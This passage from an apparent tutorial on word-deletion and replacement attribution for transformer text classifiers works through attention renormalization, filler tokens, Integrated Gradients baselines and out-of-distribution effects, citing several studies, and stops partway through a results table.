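Attention weights add up to one, so deleting a token redistributes its weight among the others. For example, a single attention head might compute the output at one position from three tokens whose weights before normalization are 5, 3 and 2. Each of these weights is the exponential of the match between the query and the token's key. The tokens' values are 2, 0 and −1, single numbers here instead of vectors. We leave out position vectors, biases and normalization layers, so deleting a token changes neither the values of the others nor their weights before normalization.

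The output for the full text is

(5 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) / 10 = 0.8

Without the first token, the remaining weights sum to 5, so the normalized weights of the other two tokens rise from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The output becomes −0.4.

The first token contributed 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to the original output. Subtracting only this contribution would leave −0.2. Renormalizing doubles the weights of the other tokens, which turns −0.2 into −0.4. Of the total change of 1.2, 1.0 comes from the lost contribution and 0.2 from the renormalization.

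The second token shows the effect of renormalization on its own. Its value is 0, so it contributes nothing to the sum, but it takes up 30 per cent of the weight. Deleting it raises the output from 0.8 to 1.14, so its leave-one-out score is −0.34, which looks as if the token had pushed the output down.

In general, if the removed token has normalized weight α and value v, and the weighted average of the remaining values is m, the output falls by

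α(v − m)

The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value, v, is from the average of the other tokens' values, m. If v equals m, deleting the token doesn't change the head's output, even if the head gives that token most of its weight.

Replacing the first token with a zero vector has a slightly different effect, which Gong (2026) derives in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*. A zero key gives a match of 0 with every query, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the empty token still takes a share of the attention. If the other tokens' weights sum to Z before normalization, each of their normalized weights is Z/(Z+1) times what it would be without the empty token. Here Z is 5, so the output is −0.4 × 5/6, or about −0.33.

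| Edit | Normalized weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First token deleted | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.40 |
| First token replaced with a zero vector | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Second token deleted | 0.71, 0.29 | 1.14 |

In a real model, the empty token would rarely have a weight of exactly 1 and a value of exactly 0. Gong notes that an added position vector or a bias can turn a zero vector into a non-zero one. Even without them, a zero query matches all keys equally, so its attention output is the plain average of all the visible values, and the next layer receives a blend of the context where the word used to be.

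A real model also combines many heads and layers nonlinearly, so a small change in one layer can grow or disappear in the next. The arithmetic for a single head explains where a change comes from, but we can't get the score by adding up these changes over all heads.

### Encoders, decoders and sentence pairs

Which tokens' vectors change depends on the direction of attention. In an encoder, which attends in both directions, deleting "bonehead" can change the vectors of tokens on either side of it, even those of [CLS], "the" and "smartest", which keep their positions.

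In a decoder, the output at position t is a weighted average over the positions up to t:

yₜ = (1/Zₜ) Σₛ≤ₜ exp(qₜᵀkₛ/√d) vₛ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and Zₜ is the sum of the exponentials. The formula doesn't include any token after position t, which is why Liu and colleagues could reuse the results for tokens before a deleted passage. When we delete "bonehead", only the vectors from "comedy" onwards can change.

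Deleting an early word therefore disturbs more of a decoder's vectors than deleting a late one. Early words don't necessarily get larger scores, though, because the model computes its prediction from only one of these vectors. If the classification layer uses the last token's vector, deleting "summer" makes it use the vector of "the" instead, and few reviews end in "the". The score for "summer" then includes the effect of classifying from a different token. A prompt that ends with a fixed instruction or a special token avoids this, because the last token stays the same whichever word of the review we delete.

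In tasks with two input texts, a [SEP] token separates them. Take "a man is sleeping" and "a man is awake", with one token per word. Deleting "man" from the first sentence shifts "is", "sleeping", the first [SEP], the entire second sentence and the final [SEP] one position earlier, so eight tokens get new position vectors. The first word of the second sentence now occupies the position that used to hold the separator. Deleting "man" from the second sentence instead shifts only "is", "awake" and the final [SEP]. In both cases, each remaining word keeps the vector that marks its sentence.

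In an encoder with absolute positions, the score for a word in the first sentence includes a larger disturbance than the score for the same word in the second. This matters when we compare the two sentences, for instance to find out whether an SNLI classifier relies more on the premise or the hypothesis.

Deleting a word from a long document can also add new text to the input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and Hase and colleagues cut longer documents to fit. If a program deletes a word before cutting the document, a token that used to fall beyond the limit moves into the input. To prevent this, the program has to cut the document first.

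### Separating the shift from the loss

A deletion score reflects both the loss of the word and all these side effects, but we can separate out the position shift by comparing deletion with an attention mask. The mask leaves the word in the sequence but stops the other tokens from attending to it. In the version that Hase and colleagues used, the program sets the word's attention weights to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. Deletion also renormalizes the attention over the remaining tokens, but their supplement notes that the mask, unlike deletion, leaves those tokens' position embeddings unchanged.

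If f(x_mask) is the prediction with the word masked in every layer, the deletion score splits into two parts:

f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) = [f(x) − f(x_mask)] + [f(x_mask) − f(x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the word while the others keep their positions, and the second is the effect of then closing the gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full line, 0.60 with "smartest" masked and 0.55 with it deleted. The score of 0.35 then consists of 0.30 from masking the word and 0.05 from closing the gap.

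The comparison works only if both runs use the same remaining tokens, so we should delete token IDs rather than characters. The classifier must also not take its prediction from the masked token. Some software accepts position numbers as an input, which Sinha and colleagues used to shift their sentences. With such software, we can get f(x_mask) more simply by deleting the token and giving the others their original position numbers. The remaining tokens then have the same keys, values and normalized attention weights as under the mask, so the prediction is the same apart from rounding.

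The second bracket is the difference between two edited inputs, neither of which is neutral. Masking leaves a gap in the position numbers (1, 3, 4) that ordinary text never has. If the second bracket is large, the prediction depends on the positions of the later words, but we can't tell from this which edited input better represents a text without the word. If it is close to zero, closing the gap made little difference to this prediction, and most of the score comes from the lost word and the renormalized attention.

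Reporting both scores keeps this information, which averaging them would lose. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and replacement with [MASK]. This makes the results less dependent on any single removal method, but readers can't tell whether the shift in positions affected them.

The mask combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of renormalization, since both happen in the first bracket. To separate them, we could keep all the attention weights unchanged and set only the deleted token's value to zero. In the three-token example, this gives −0.2 instead of −0.4. But the remaining tokens' weights would then add up to only 0.5, so the head's output would be weaker than what the later layers normally receive.

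## Replacing a word instead of deleting it

Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position. Many researchers avoid this by putting something in the word's place, so that the text keeps its length. The score is still the original prediction minus the prediction for the edited text. If two replacement rules give different scores for the same word, the original prediction cancels out of the difference:

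a_UNK − a_MASK = [f(x) − f(x_UNK)] − [f(x) − f(x_MASK)] = f(x_MASK) − f(x_UNK)

The disagreement therefore comes entirely from how the classifier responds to the two edited texts. Its response depends largely on whether similar texts occurred in training. For a BERT classifier, the usual rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What is at the word's position | In pre-training | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
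| Deletion | The next word | Common if the shorter text reads naturally | Same |
| [UNK] | The vector for unknown text | Rare | Only if the texts contain unknown symbols |
| [MASK] | The vector for a hidden word | About 12 per cent of tokens | Never |
| [PAD], left visible | The vector for filler | Never visible | Never visible |
| Zero vector | No word embedding | Never | Never |
| Attention mask | Nothing that other tokens can use | Only after the end of a text | Same |
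| Another word | An ordinary word vector | Always | Always |

Every rule except deletion keeps the input the same length, as long as each piece of a word is replaced with its own filler. But the number of fillers reveals how many pieces the word had.

### Special tokens, zeros and masks

BERT's tokenizer produces [UNK] for symbols outside its vocabulary, such as a rare emoji. The model has a vector for this token but little training on it. [UNK] may also become a weak sign of a positive review if most unknown symbols in the fine-tuning reviews are emoji in enthusiastic posts. Every score from replacing a word with [UNK] would then include the effect of adding that sign. RoBERTa has practically never processed an unknown token, because its vocabulary can spell out any text in bytes and its tokenizer doesn't need one.

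In pre-training, BERT learned to predict the word hidden by [MASK] from the vector it computes at that position. In "the film is [MASK] good", the lower layers may compute a vector close to that of "very" at the masked position, and the upper layers can pass this on to [CLS]. Because [MASK] marks a word as hidden, a masking score is closer than a deletion score to the effect of not knowing the word. However, fine-tuning changes the whole network and includes no [MASK] tokens, so the classifier may no longer handle the token as the pre-trained model did.

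An attention mask normally hides [PAD] from the other tokens, so training hardly changes its vector. Replacing a word with [PAD] and masking its position gives the same result as masking the original word. If the position stays visible, the other tokens attend to a vector that was hidden from them during training.

Pham and colleagues call one of their variants "zero" but implement it with the [PAD] token. The two operations would be the same only if BERT's embedding for [PAD] were all zeros, and nothing in BERT's design requires that.

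Neither training stage includes a true zero vector either. As Gong showed, a zeroed word still takes a share of the attention, and adding a position vector can make its vector non-zero again. An attention mask removes that share. BERT has processed texts with positions hidden by an attention mask, but only after the end of the text.

### Ordinary words as replacements

An ordinary word is the only filler that appears often in both training stages, and a well-chosen one also keeps the sentence grammatical. However, a neutral word is hard to find. "Film" is weak evidence of whether a review is positive, but it helps a classifier that sorts articles by topic. A word that is neutral by itself may also change the meaning of the phrase around it.

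Harbecke and Alt give an example from SST-2, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled negative with a probability close to 1. They replaced "forced" with words that BERT proposed. The probability of "negative" stayed at about 1 with "old" and was 0.99 with "young", but it fell to 0.074 with "ancient" and 0.0065 with "real". Although most people would accept all four words as neutral, using "old" as the standard filler would give "forced" a score of about 0, while using "ancient" would give it about 0.93.

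Using a random word avoids having to choose a replacement, and BERT's pre-training included random words at about 1.5 per cent of positions. With a single draw, the score can depend on which word was drawn. Averaging over many draws helps, but most random words don't fit the sentence, so the average mainly measures how the classifier responds to odd sentences. A language model can instead supply replacements that fit the context.

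### One line under four rules

The numbers below are invented and continue the earlier example, in which a classifier gives "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The neutral replacements change "smartest" to "latest", "bonehead" to "new", "comedy" to "film" and "of" to "for". Each cell contains the probability after the edit, followed by the score.

| Word | Deletion | [UNK] | [MASK] | Neutral word |
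|---|---|---|---|---|
| smartest | 0.55 (0.35) | 0.62 (0.28) | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.58 (0.32) |
| bonehead | 0.97 (−0.07) | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.93 (−0.03) | 0.98 (−0.08) |
| comedy | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| of | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.09) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.02) |

"Smartest" ranks first under every rule, so the claim that it matters most doesn't depend on the filler. "Comedy" ranks second under deletion and third under [UNK], behind "of". "Bonehead" counts against the positive label under deletion, [MASK] and the neutral word, but in its favor under [UNK].

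If a filler lowered the probability by the same amount at every position, it would add a constant to every score. That could make a small negative score positive, but it could not change the order of the scores. Here, though, [UNK] lowers the probability more in place of "of" than in place of "comedy", perhaps because an unknown symbol between "comedy" and "the" makes the phrase harder to process.

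The [MASK] column also shows why a small score can mislead. "Smartest" scores only 0.12, possibly because the classifier can infer from "the [MASK] comedy of the summer" that the missing word is a superlative, and superlatives in such phrases are usually praise. The classifier may depend heavily on there being a superlative and much less on which one it is.

Real scores can differ even more in size. In the "condescending" sentence, Harbecke and Alt's largest score was 1 when they deleted a word and 0.35 when they replaced a word with RoBERTa's unknown token. So deleting one word lowered the probability of the correct label from almost 1 to almost 0.

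### Measured agreement in 2020

Across whole datasets, Harbecke and Alt also compared the rules with their own method, which averages over replacements from BERT. For each text in the development set, they scored every word for the correct label and calculated the Pearson correlation between their method's scores and those from each other rule. They then averaged the correlations over the set.

| Task | Language-model replacement and deletion | Language-model replacement and [UNK] |
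|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SST-2: is a review positive or negative? | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A Pearson correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores from one method, so the filler shifting every score equally cannot explain these low figures. The difference between the rules must vary from word to word. The CoLA result makes sense because that classifier judges grammaticality. Deleting almost any necessary word makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable, whereas a replacement from a language model often keeps it acceptable.

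Harbecke and Alt concluded that other occlusion methods cannot approximate their explanations. The correlations support this, but they don't show which explanation is better. They also don't establish much about whether deletion and [UNK] agree. In a single text where their method's correlations with deletion and [UNK] were 0.60 and 0.58, the correlation between deletion and [UNK] could be anywhere from −0.30 to almost 1. The classifiers were RoBERTa models from 2020, and the agreement has to be measured again for a different model.

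### Emptying the whole input

Many attribution methods compare the text with a reference in which every word is gone. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, starts from a set of baseline vectors b, one per position, and moves in a straight line to the text's actual embeddings e. At each point it computes the gradient, the slope of the output F for a small change in each embedding. The score of word i is

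IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(b + α(e − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full text. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 100 points. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the reference, here F(e) − F(b).

A two-label classifier may give one label a higher probability even on the reference. The two probabilities are both 0.50 only if the labels' logits are equal, and fine-tuning on reviews that all contain words doesn't set the logits for an empty review to any particular value.

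It isn't even clear what a neutral output would be. Only 9 per cent of the Wikipedia comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2021) are toxic, so without any text a good guess for "toxic" would be 0.09 rather than 0.50. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a 0.30 probability of being toxic. If its output for the empty input is 0.09, the word scores add up to 0.21, and the comment as a whole counts for "toxic". If that output is 0.50, the scores add up to −0.20, and the comment counts against it. Leave-one-out scores would be the same in both cases, since their formula doesn't include the prediction for the empty input.

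A program can also empty an input in several ways, by removing every word or by filling every position with [MASK], [PAD] or zeros, and each can give a different output. A filler that works for one word may not work for a whole text. BERT's pre-training hid about two or three tokens in a text of twenty, so a review with one [MASK] resembles the texts BERT processed in pre-training, but a row of twenty [MASK] tokens does not.

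*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a reference prompt for a language model by replacing all the tokens to be explained with the end-of-sequence token (EOS) and keeping the rest. It measures how the log-probability of a fixed response changes between the reference and the original prompt, then divides this change among the replaced tokens. For example, if a step in the network computes h = a², and a is 0 in the reference and 3 in the original, the method uses the slope of the straight line between these two points, which is 3. Multiplying this slope by the change in a gives 9, the actual change in h. The ordinary gradient at a = 3 is 6, which would give 18. When two factors of a product change at once, the method splits the joint part of the change equally between them. Applying these rules backward through the whole network gives signed scores that add up to the measured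 change.

If the text and the reference differ in only one token, this method assigns the whole difference in the model's output to that token, so its score equals the leave-one-out score with the same filler. Integrated Gradients gives the same score, apart from the error in approximating the integral. When the reference replaces every word, a word's score also depends on how the model responds to texts in which the other words are partly or wholly gone, so it is not the effect of removing that word from an otherwise intact text.

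### Planted shortcuts

Nobody knows which words in a real review an attribution method should score highest for a given classifier. Bastings and colleagues therefore created texts for which the answer was known. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted one of them at a random position in copies of existing texts and set the label according to the token. These copies made the training set 20 per cent larger. BERT classifiers trained on the mixture reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy on test texts that all contained inserted tokens, while classifiers trained on the original data reached 50 per cent, which is chance. The inserted token therefore had to be the most important one in these texts, and a good method should rank it first.

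For Integrated Gradients with the logit as the output, the share of texts in which it did so varied greatly with the baseline:

| Baseline | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

IMDB consists of film reviews about ten times as long as the texts in SST-2. [PAD] did best on the short texts and worst on the long ones, so a baseline chosen on SST-2 would have failed on IMDB. When Bastings and colleagues used the probability instead of the logit, the figures for [MASK] fell to 0.48, 0.80 and 0.28, even with 1,000 points along the path. In older LSTM networks, the choice of baseline hardly affected this test, since zeros, [UNK] and padding all scored at least 0.99 with the logit.

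They also planted shortcuts that needed two tokens. In one, the first token determined the label only if the second was also present. For this pair, the [MASK] baseline found on average only 50 to 62 per cent of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset. A simpler method, which ranks the words of the original text by the length of their gradient and needs no baseline, did much better on BERT. It scored 0.99 for the single token on all three datasets and between 0.87 and 0.99 for the pair.

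LIME is closer to leave-one-out because it also runs the model on edited texts. With BERT, [UNK] worked better than [MASK] in almost all settings, and erasing the words worked worse than either on average. On SST-2, for the token that needed a second token, [UNK] scored 0.88 and [MASK] 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that [UNK] did better because fine-tuning included it, both as a stand-in for unknown text and through word dropout, which replaces random words with [UNK]. Fine-tuning did not include [MASK]. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and all their results come from a single training run per model.

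The experiment didn't test leave-one-out, so these figures don't give its error rate. LIME's copies contain many fillers at once, so the choice of filler probably matters more there than when a single word changes. The experiment shows that two researchers can both report "Integrated Gradients on BERT" and reach opposite conclusions about a token that certainly drives the prediction.

### Fillers for generative models

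BERT classifiers are trained on inputs containing [MASK] during pretraining but not during fine-tuning. Diffusion language models use [MASK] throughout their main training, learning to restore texts in which it has replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. They generate text by filling in masked positions.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that this training gives their model, Steerling-8B, a learned state of "no information at this position" for [MASK]. In their view, an attribution is valid only if training included the edited inputs that define it. Autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token, usually have no such state, and they never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information.

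This is a good reason to prefer [MASK] in a diffusion model, whose training also covers the fully masked input, unlike BERT's pre-training. But the rest of the text still carries information about the masked word. The model has learned to predict masked words, so it can restore the "of" in "comedy of the summer" almost with certainty, and this alone will bring the score for "of" close to zero.

Madsen and colleagues compute their scores with Integrated Gradients, along a path from the [MASK] vector to the actual token. Only the two ends of the path match the training they describe, although they present the path as made up of states from training. The points in between are blends of [MASK] and a word, which that training doesn't include. Replacing the word with [MASK] and running the model again would avoid these blends.

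For autoregressive models, researchers still have to choose among unfamiliar fillers. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the choice affected their results. They compared their new gradient-based attribution methods, called Scopes, with Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method on six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. For each method, they replaced the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used zero vectors as the replacements first, then padding tokens, which they left visible to the other tokens.

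The main conclusion held on the LLaMA and Qwen models. The Scopes kept their ranking relative to the older methods, and with padding a Scope was best or tied for best in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The results were different on the Gemma models. On passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word, the summary scores for Gemma-3 1B with zeros ranged from −0.69 for Integrated Gradients to −1.67 for the best Scope (lower is better). With padding, all the methods scored −0.80 or −0.81, so the test was of little use for comparing them. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients was best with zeros, and Temperature Scope was worst apart from random choice. With padding, Temperature Scope was best.

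When choosing a padding token, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues wanted to avoid tokens that mark the beginning or end of a sequence, because these can act as attention sinks, which attract a large share of the attention regardless of the text. They could not fully do this with Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text. Liang and colleagues chose the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as their filler on Qwen models. In the middle of a prompt, such a token may also signal that one document has ended and another has begun.

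The check compared attribution methods with many tokens replaced at once, so it doesn't show whether the words of a single text would keep their ranking by leave-one-out score if the filler changed. Scoring the text again with a second filler would test this.

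## Why removal can produce inputs unlike the training data

Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, even though it leaves only ordinary tokens and adds nothing unusual, such as a special token or a zero vector. The classifier's output for the shortened text may then have little to do with the missing word.

### Ungrammatical, improbable and unfamiliar

Hase and colleagues define an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it does not come from the distribution behind the model's training data. For a fine-tuned model, the relevant data are the fine-tuning data. A sentence from a chemistry article is therefore OOD for a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, even though BERT's pre-training data included English Wikipedia.

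This definition is hard to apply to a single text, because we only have a sample from the distribution and almost any twenty-word review will be missing from it. People therefore judge by other signs, such as grammar and probability, which can disagree. Deleting "of" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" leaves an ungrammatical phrase. Deleting "comedy" leaves "the smartest bonehead of the summer", which is grammatical but improbable in a film review. In both cases, training may or may not have done much to determine the classifier's output for texts of that kind.

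Whether deleting a word produces an unfamiliar input depends on the classifier's training data. SST-2 contains phrases as well as whole sentences, so a classifier fine-tuned on it has learned from many fragments and may handle another one well. A classifier fine-tuned only on complete, edited reviews saw no fragments during fine-tuning. The direct problem for a deletion score is unfamiliar text rather than ungrammatical text. If the classifier learned to label ungrammatical text during training, its output for such text is as well founded as its other outputs.

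### Classifiers that respond to broken grammar

Harbecke and Alt describe a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but deleting any word makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the label changes to negative. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.10 in every case, then "a" and "masterpiece" both score 0.85.

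Another example is "It's a failure.", with "negative" as the target class. Deletion makes this sentence ungrammatical too, but the classifier already labels it negative, so all the scores are close to zero, even the one for "failure". The scores reflect only the classifier's response to bad grammar, but a user would conclude from them that every word matters in favourable reviews and none in unfavourable ones.

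Harbecke and Alt's classifier is hypothetical. Their RoBERTa model seems to have behaved differently on at least the "condescending" line, where a single deletion changed its prediction from negative to positive. To look for the problem in a real classifier, we could compare the scores of words such as "of" and "the" in reviews it labels positive with their scores in reviews it labels negative. If these words have large scores in only one group, the classifier is probably responding to the damage caused by deletion.

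CoLA is a grammaticality task, so a classifier should respond to broken grammar. Harbecke and Alt quote "many evidence was provided." as an unacceptable example. Deleting "many" makes the sentence acceptable, so a good classifier should change its label, and the large score for "many" then identifies the error. Deleting "They" from the acceptable sentence "They can sing." makes it unacceptable, so the label should change here too.

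Many of CoLA's 10,000 sentences are ungrammatical, so sentences broken by deletion are not out-of-distribution in the usual way. However, deletion changes the correct answer, so a word's high attribution score on CoLA can mean only that the sentence needs some word in that position.

### Confident predictions on nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that a classifier can remain confident in a prediction even when the text no longer contains enough evidence for it. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest leave-one-out score, rescoring the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they approximated the scores with gradients, which they report selected the same words for removal. They also kept several candidate texts at each step to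 find the shortest version that preserved the prediction.

Feng and colleagues applied this shortening procedure to three models, none of them a transformer. One answered questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), another compared sentence pairs (SNLI), and the third answered questions about pictures (VQA). They shortened only the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence, and left the paragraph, picture or first sentence intact. Crowd workers then tried to solve examples that the models had solved, in both their original and shortened forms.

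| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 for all of SNLI | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |

(The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers.)

For example, one SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

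This happens partly because the paragraph remained in the input. A paragraph about Tesla's money offers few plausible answers, so a model can do well while ignoring most of the question. The procedure also searches for texts on which the model keeps its prediction, so the results do not measure how often a randomly shortened text would get a confident answer.

Input reduction can also reveal faults that leave-one-out would miss because they appear only after several words are removed. Other faults appear as soon as one word is removed. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model treated "Broncos" as the least important word, although the paragraph named the practice sites of two teams. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would reveal this fault by giving "Broncos" a low score. Scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In a question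 about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after a single unimportant word was removed.

Hase and colleagues found a similar result with BERT. For each SNLI example, they searched for small sets of tokens that would keep the predicted label's probability high when the classifier could attend to nothing else. They allowed 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, or about two to twelve tokens in a typical example. With the best search method, the probability averaged 1.65 percentage points higher than with the full text. Nobody checked whether people could understand the remaining tokens, and the search selected for high confidence, as input reduction does. Still, the result shows that removing most of an example doesn't necessarily make a BERT classifier uncertain.

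Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about the shortened examples. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed (from 85.71 to 85.72 per cent on SNLI), but input reduction on SQuAD stopped at an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27. Two models can thus be equally accurate on real text and respond very differently to nonsense, because ordinary training data do little to determine how a model responds to nonsense.

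### Lost information or distribution shift

When deleting a word changes a classifier's output, the cause could be the loss of the word's information or the new text being unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete version of this objection to deletion to Sara Hooker and colleagues, who proposed the ROAR test, which retrains the model on reduced inputs before measuring its accuracy.

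To express the objection as a formula, let f* be a model that learned from texts with missing words and gives them the probability that the remaining words justify. The deletion score then has two parts:

f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) = [f(x) − f*(x₋ᵢ)] + [f*(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the effect of the distribution shift. Suppose deleting "smartest" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.55, which gives the word a score of 0.35. If f* would give the shortened line 0.70, then 0.20 of the score comes from lost information and 0.15 from the shift. Running the classifier gives only the total, 0.35.

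The clearest evidence that the shift can be large comes from image models. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The network often changed its prediction even when they removed unimportant patches first. Many of the new labels, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", fitted the pattern of black squares better than what remained of the photograph. When they retrained the network on pictures with half the patches blacked out, it kept its original predictions much longer as they removed patches, so lost information cannot explain most of the earlier changes.

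A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of tokens, did much better. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches, and the model kept most of its predictions whether or not they had retrained it. This is limited evidence about deleting words from a text, because the remaining patches kept their original position encodings. The equivalent in text is an attention mask that hides a word without closing the gap. Neighbouring patches of a photograph also tend to share more information than neighbouring words do.

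Jain and colleagues write that words, unlike objects in images, are easy to remove. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give omitting words from a tokenized sequence as an example of a removal that is often infeasible. Deleting words is easy, so the doubt can only concern how the classifier responds to the remaining text.

Hase and colleagues reject Hooker's version of the objection. They argue that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because we replaced some features and the prediction changed. A model for which the edited text was in-distribution (f* in the formula) would have had different training data, so it would not be the classifier we set out to explain.

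This reply is right about the effect of an edit, but it doesn't support reading the score as the amount of information in the word, because that reading requires the score to be the first bracket alone. Hase and colleagues also consider out-of-distribution inputs a problem, but for a different reason.

### Seeds, priors and social misalignment

Their reason concerns what people expect from an explanation. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg introduced the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that contain a different kind of information from what people think they contain. For instance, a list of the words a model used would be misaligned if the model had picked those words after reaching its decision.

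Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an attribution score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. Such a score should depend on the training data and the training algorithm. But when the edited text is out-of-distribution (OOD), the training data have little influence on the model's output, and other factors matter more. One is the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and which few people reading a heatmap expect to affect it. Another is the "model prior", the tendencies that the developer's choices build into the model.

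One example is a BERT classifier fine-tuned on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, we replace the word with [MASK]. This produces the same input for every word, so the score for a word x is f(x) − f(MASK). But [MASK] never appears in the fine-tuning data, so that data doesn't determine f(MASK).

Suppose two training runs with different seeds produce classifiers that agree on every real word. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "watchable" 0.60. But f(MASK) is 0.30 in one run and 0.70 in the other:

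| Word | Probability of "positive" | Score if f(MASK) is 0.30 | Score if f(MASK) is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| watchable | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

"Watchable" counts toward the positive label in one run and against it in the other, even though both runs make the same predictions on real words. Deleting the word would not solve the problem, because only [CLS] and [SEP] would remain, and the fine-tuning data contain no empty texts either.

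The example is deliberately extreme, since it replaces the entire input. When one word is deleted from a review, the other nineteen remain, and the classifier has learned a great deal about similar texts during fine-tuning. The seed also determines less in a fine-tuned BERT than in a network trained from scratch, because every run starts from the same pre-trained weights. Hase and colleagues base the general claim on earlier findings that neural networks are sensitive to seeds and training settings even on ordinary inputs. They infer that this sensitivity must matter at least as much where there are no data to learn from.

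We can measure how much the random seed matters for a particular classifier by fine-tuning it with several seeds and comparing how much the predictions vary between runs for full texts and for shortened ones. If they vary by about the same amount, the seed is no more of a problem for the deletion scores than for the predictions themselves.

None of this matters to someone who only wants to know which word to delete from a blocked message, because any behaviour caused by the classifier's random seed also affects whether the message is blocked.

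### Five removal rules compared

Hase and colleagues also measured how robust classifiers are to different ways of removing words. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2 with ten seeds each, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in each text. They compared five removal methods: hiding the tokens with an attention mask, deleting them, or replacing them with [MASK] tokens, zero vectors or words sampled from a language model. For the sampled words, they averaged the predictions over ten samples.

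The researchers used accuracy as a proxy for how close the edited texts were to the training distribution. Because every rule removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to the rule.

The attention mask and [MASK] worked best. The better of these two beat the third-best rule by the following margins, each the largest over the removal rates:

| Classifier | SNLI | SST-2 |
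|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

On SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points behind the attention mask for RoBERTa, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points behind [MASK] for BERT. Averaging over sampled words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best removal rule. Training on edited texts, which Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training, removed nearly all the differences between the rules they retrained with.

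Because deletion and the attention mask differ only in the positions of the remaining tokens, the 4.72-point difference comes from closing the gaps. But even the lowest removal rate removes about four tokens from a typical SST-2 text, so closing the gaps shifts the remaining tokens further than a single deletion would.

When sampled words replace the removed ones, accuracy is a poor measure of how unlike the training data the text is. A language model that fills in 80 per cent of a review may write a fluent review with a different verdict. The classifier can judge the new review correctly and still miss the original label. The low accuracy could then come from misleading content in normal-looking text, which is a fault of the replacement rule but not an out-of-distribution problem.

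### One deleted word and many

Pham and colleagues tested single deletions, which are much milder edits. They compared these deletions with single-word replacements made by BERT and with LIME's samples, which lack about half of the tokens on average. The table gives the accuracy of their BERT classifiers, with the drop in percentage points. The SST column covers only whole sentences, so its first figure is lower than the 92.66 per cent on SST-2.

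| Input | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
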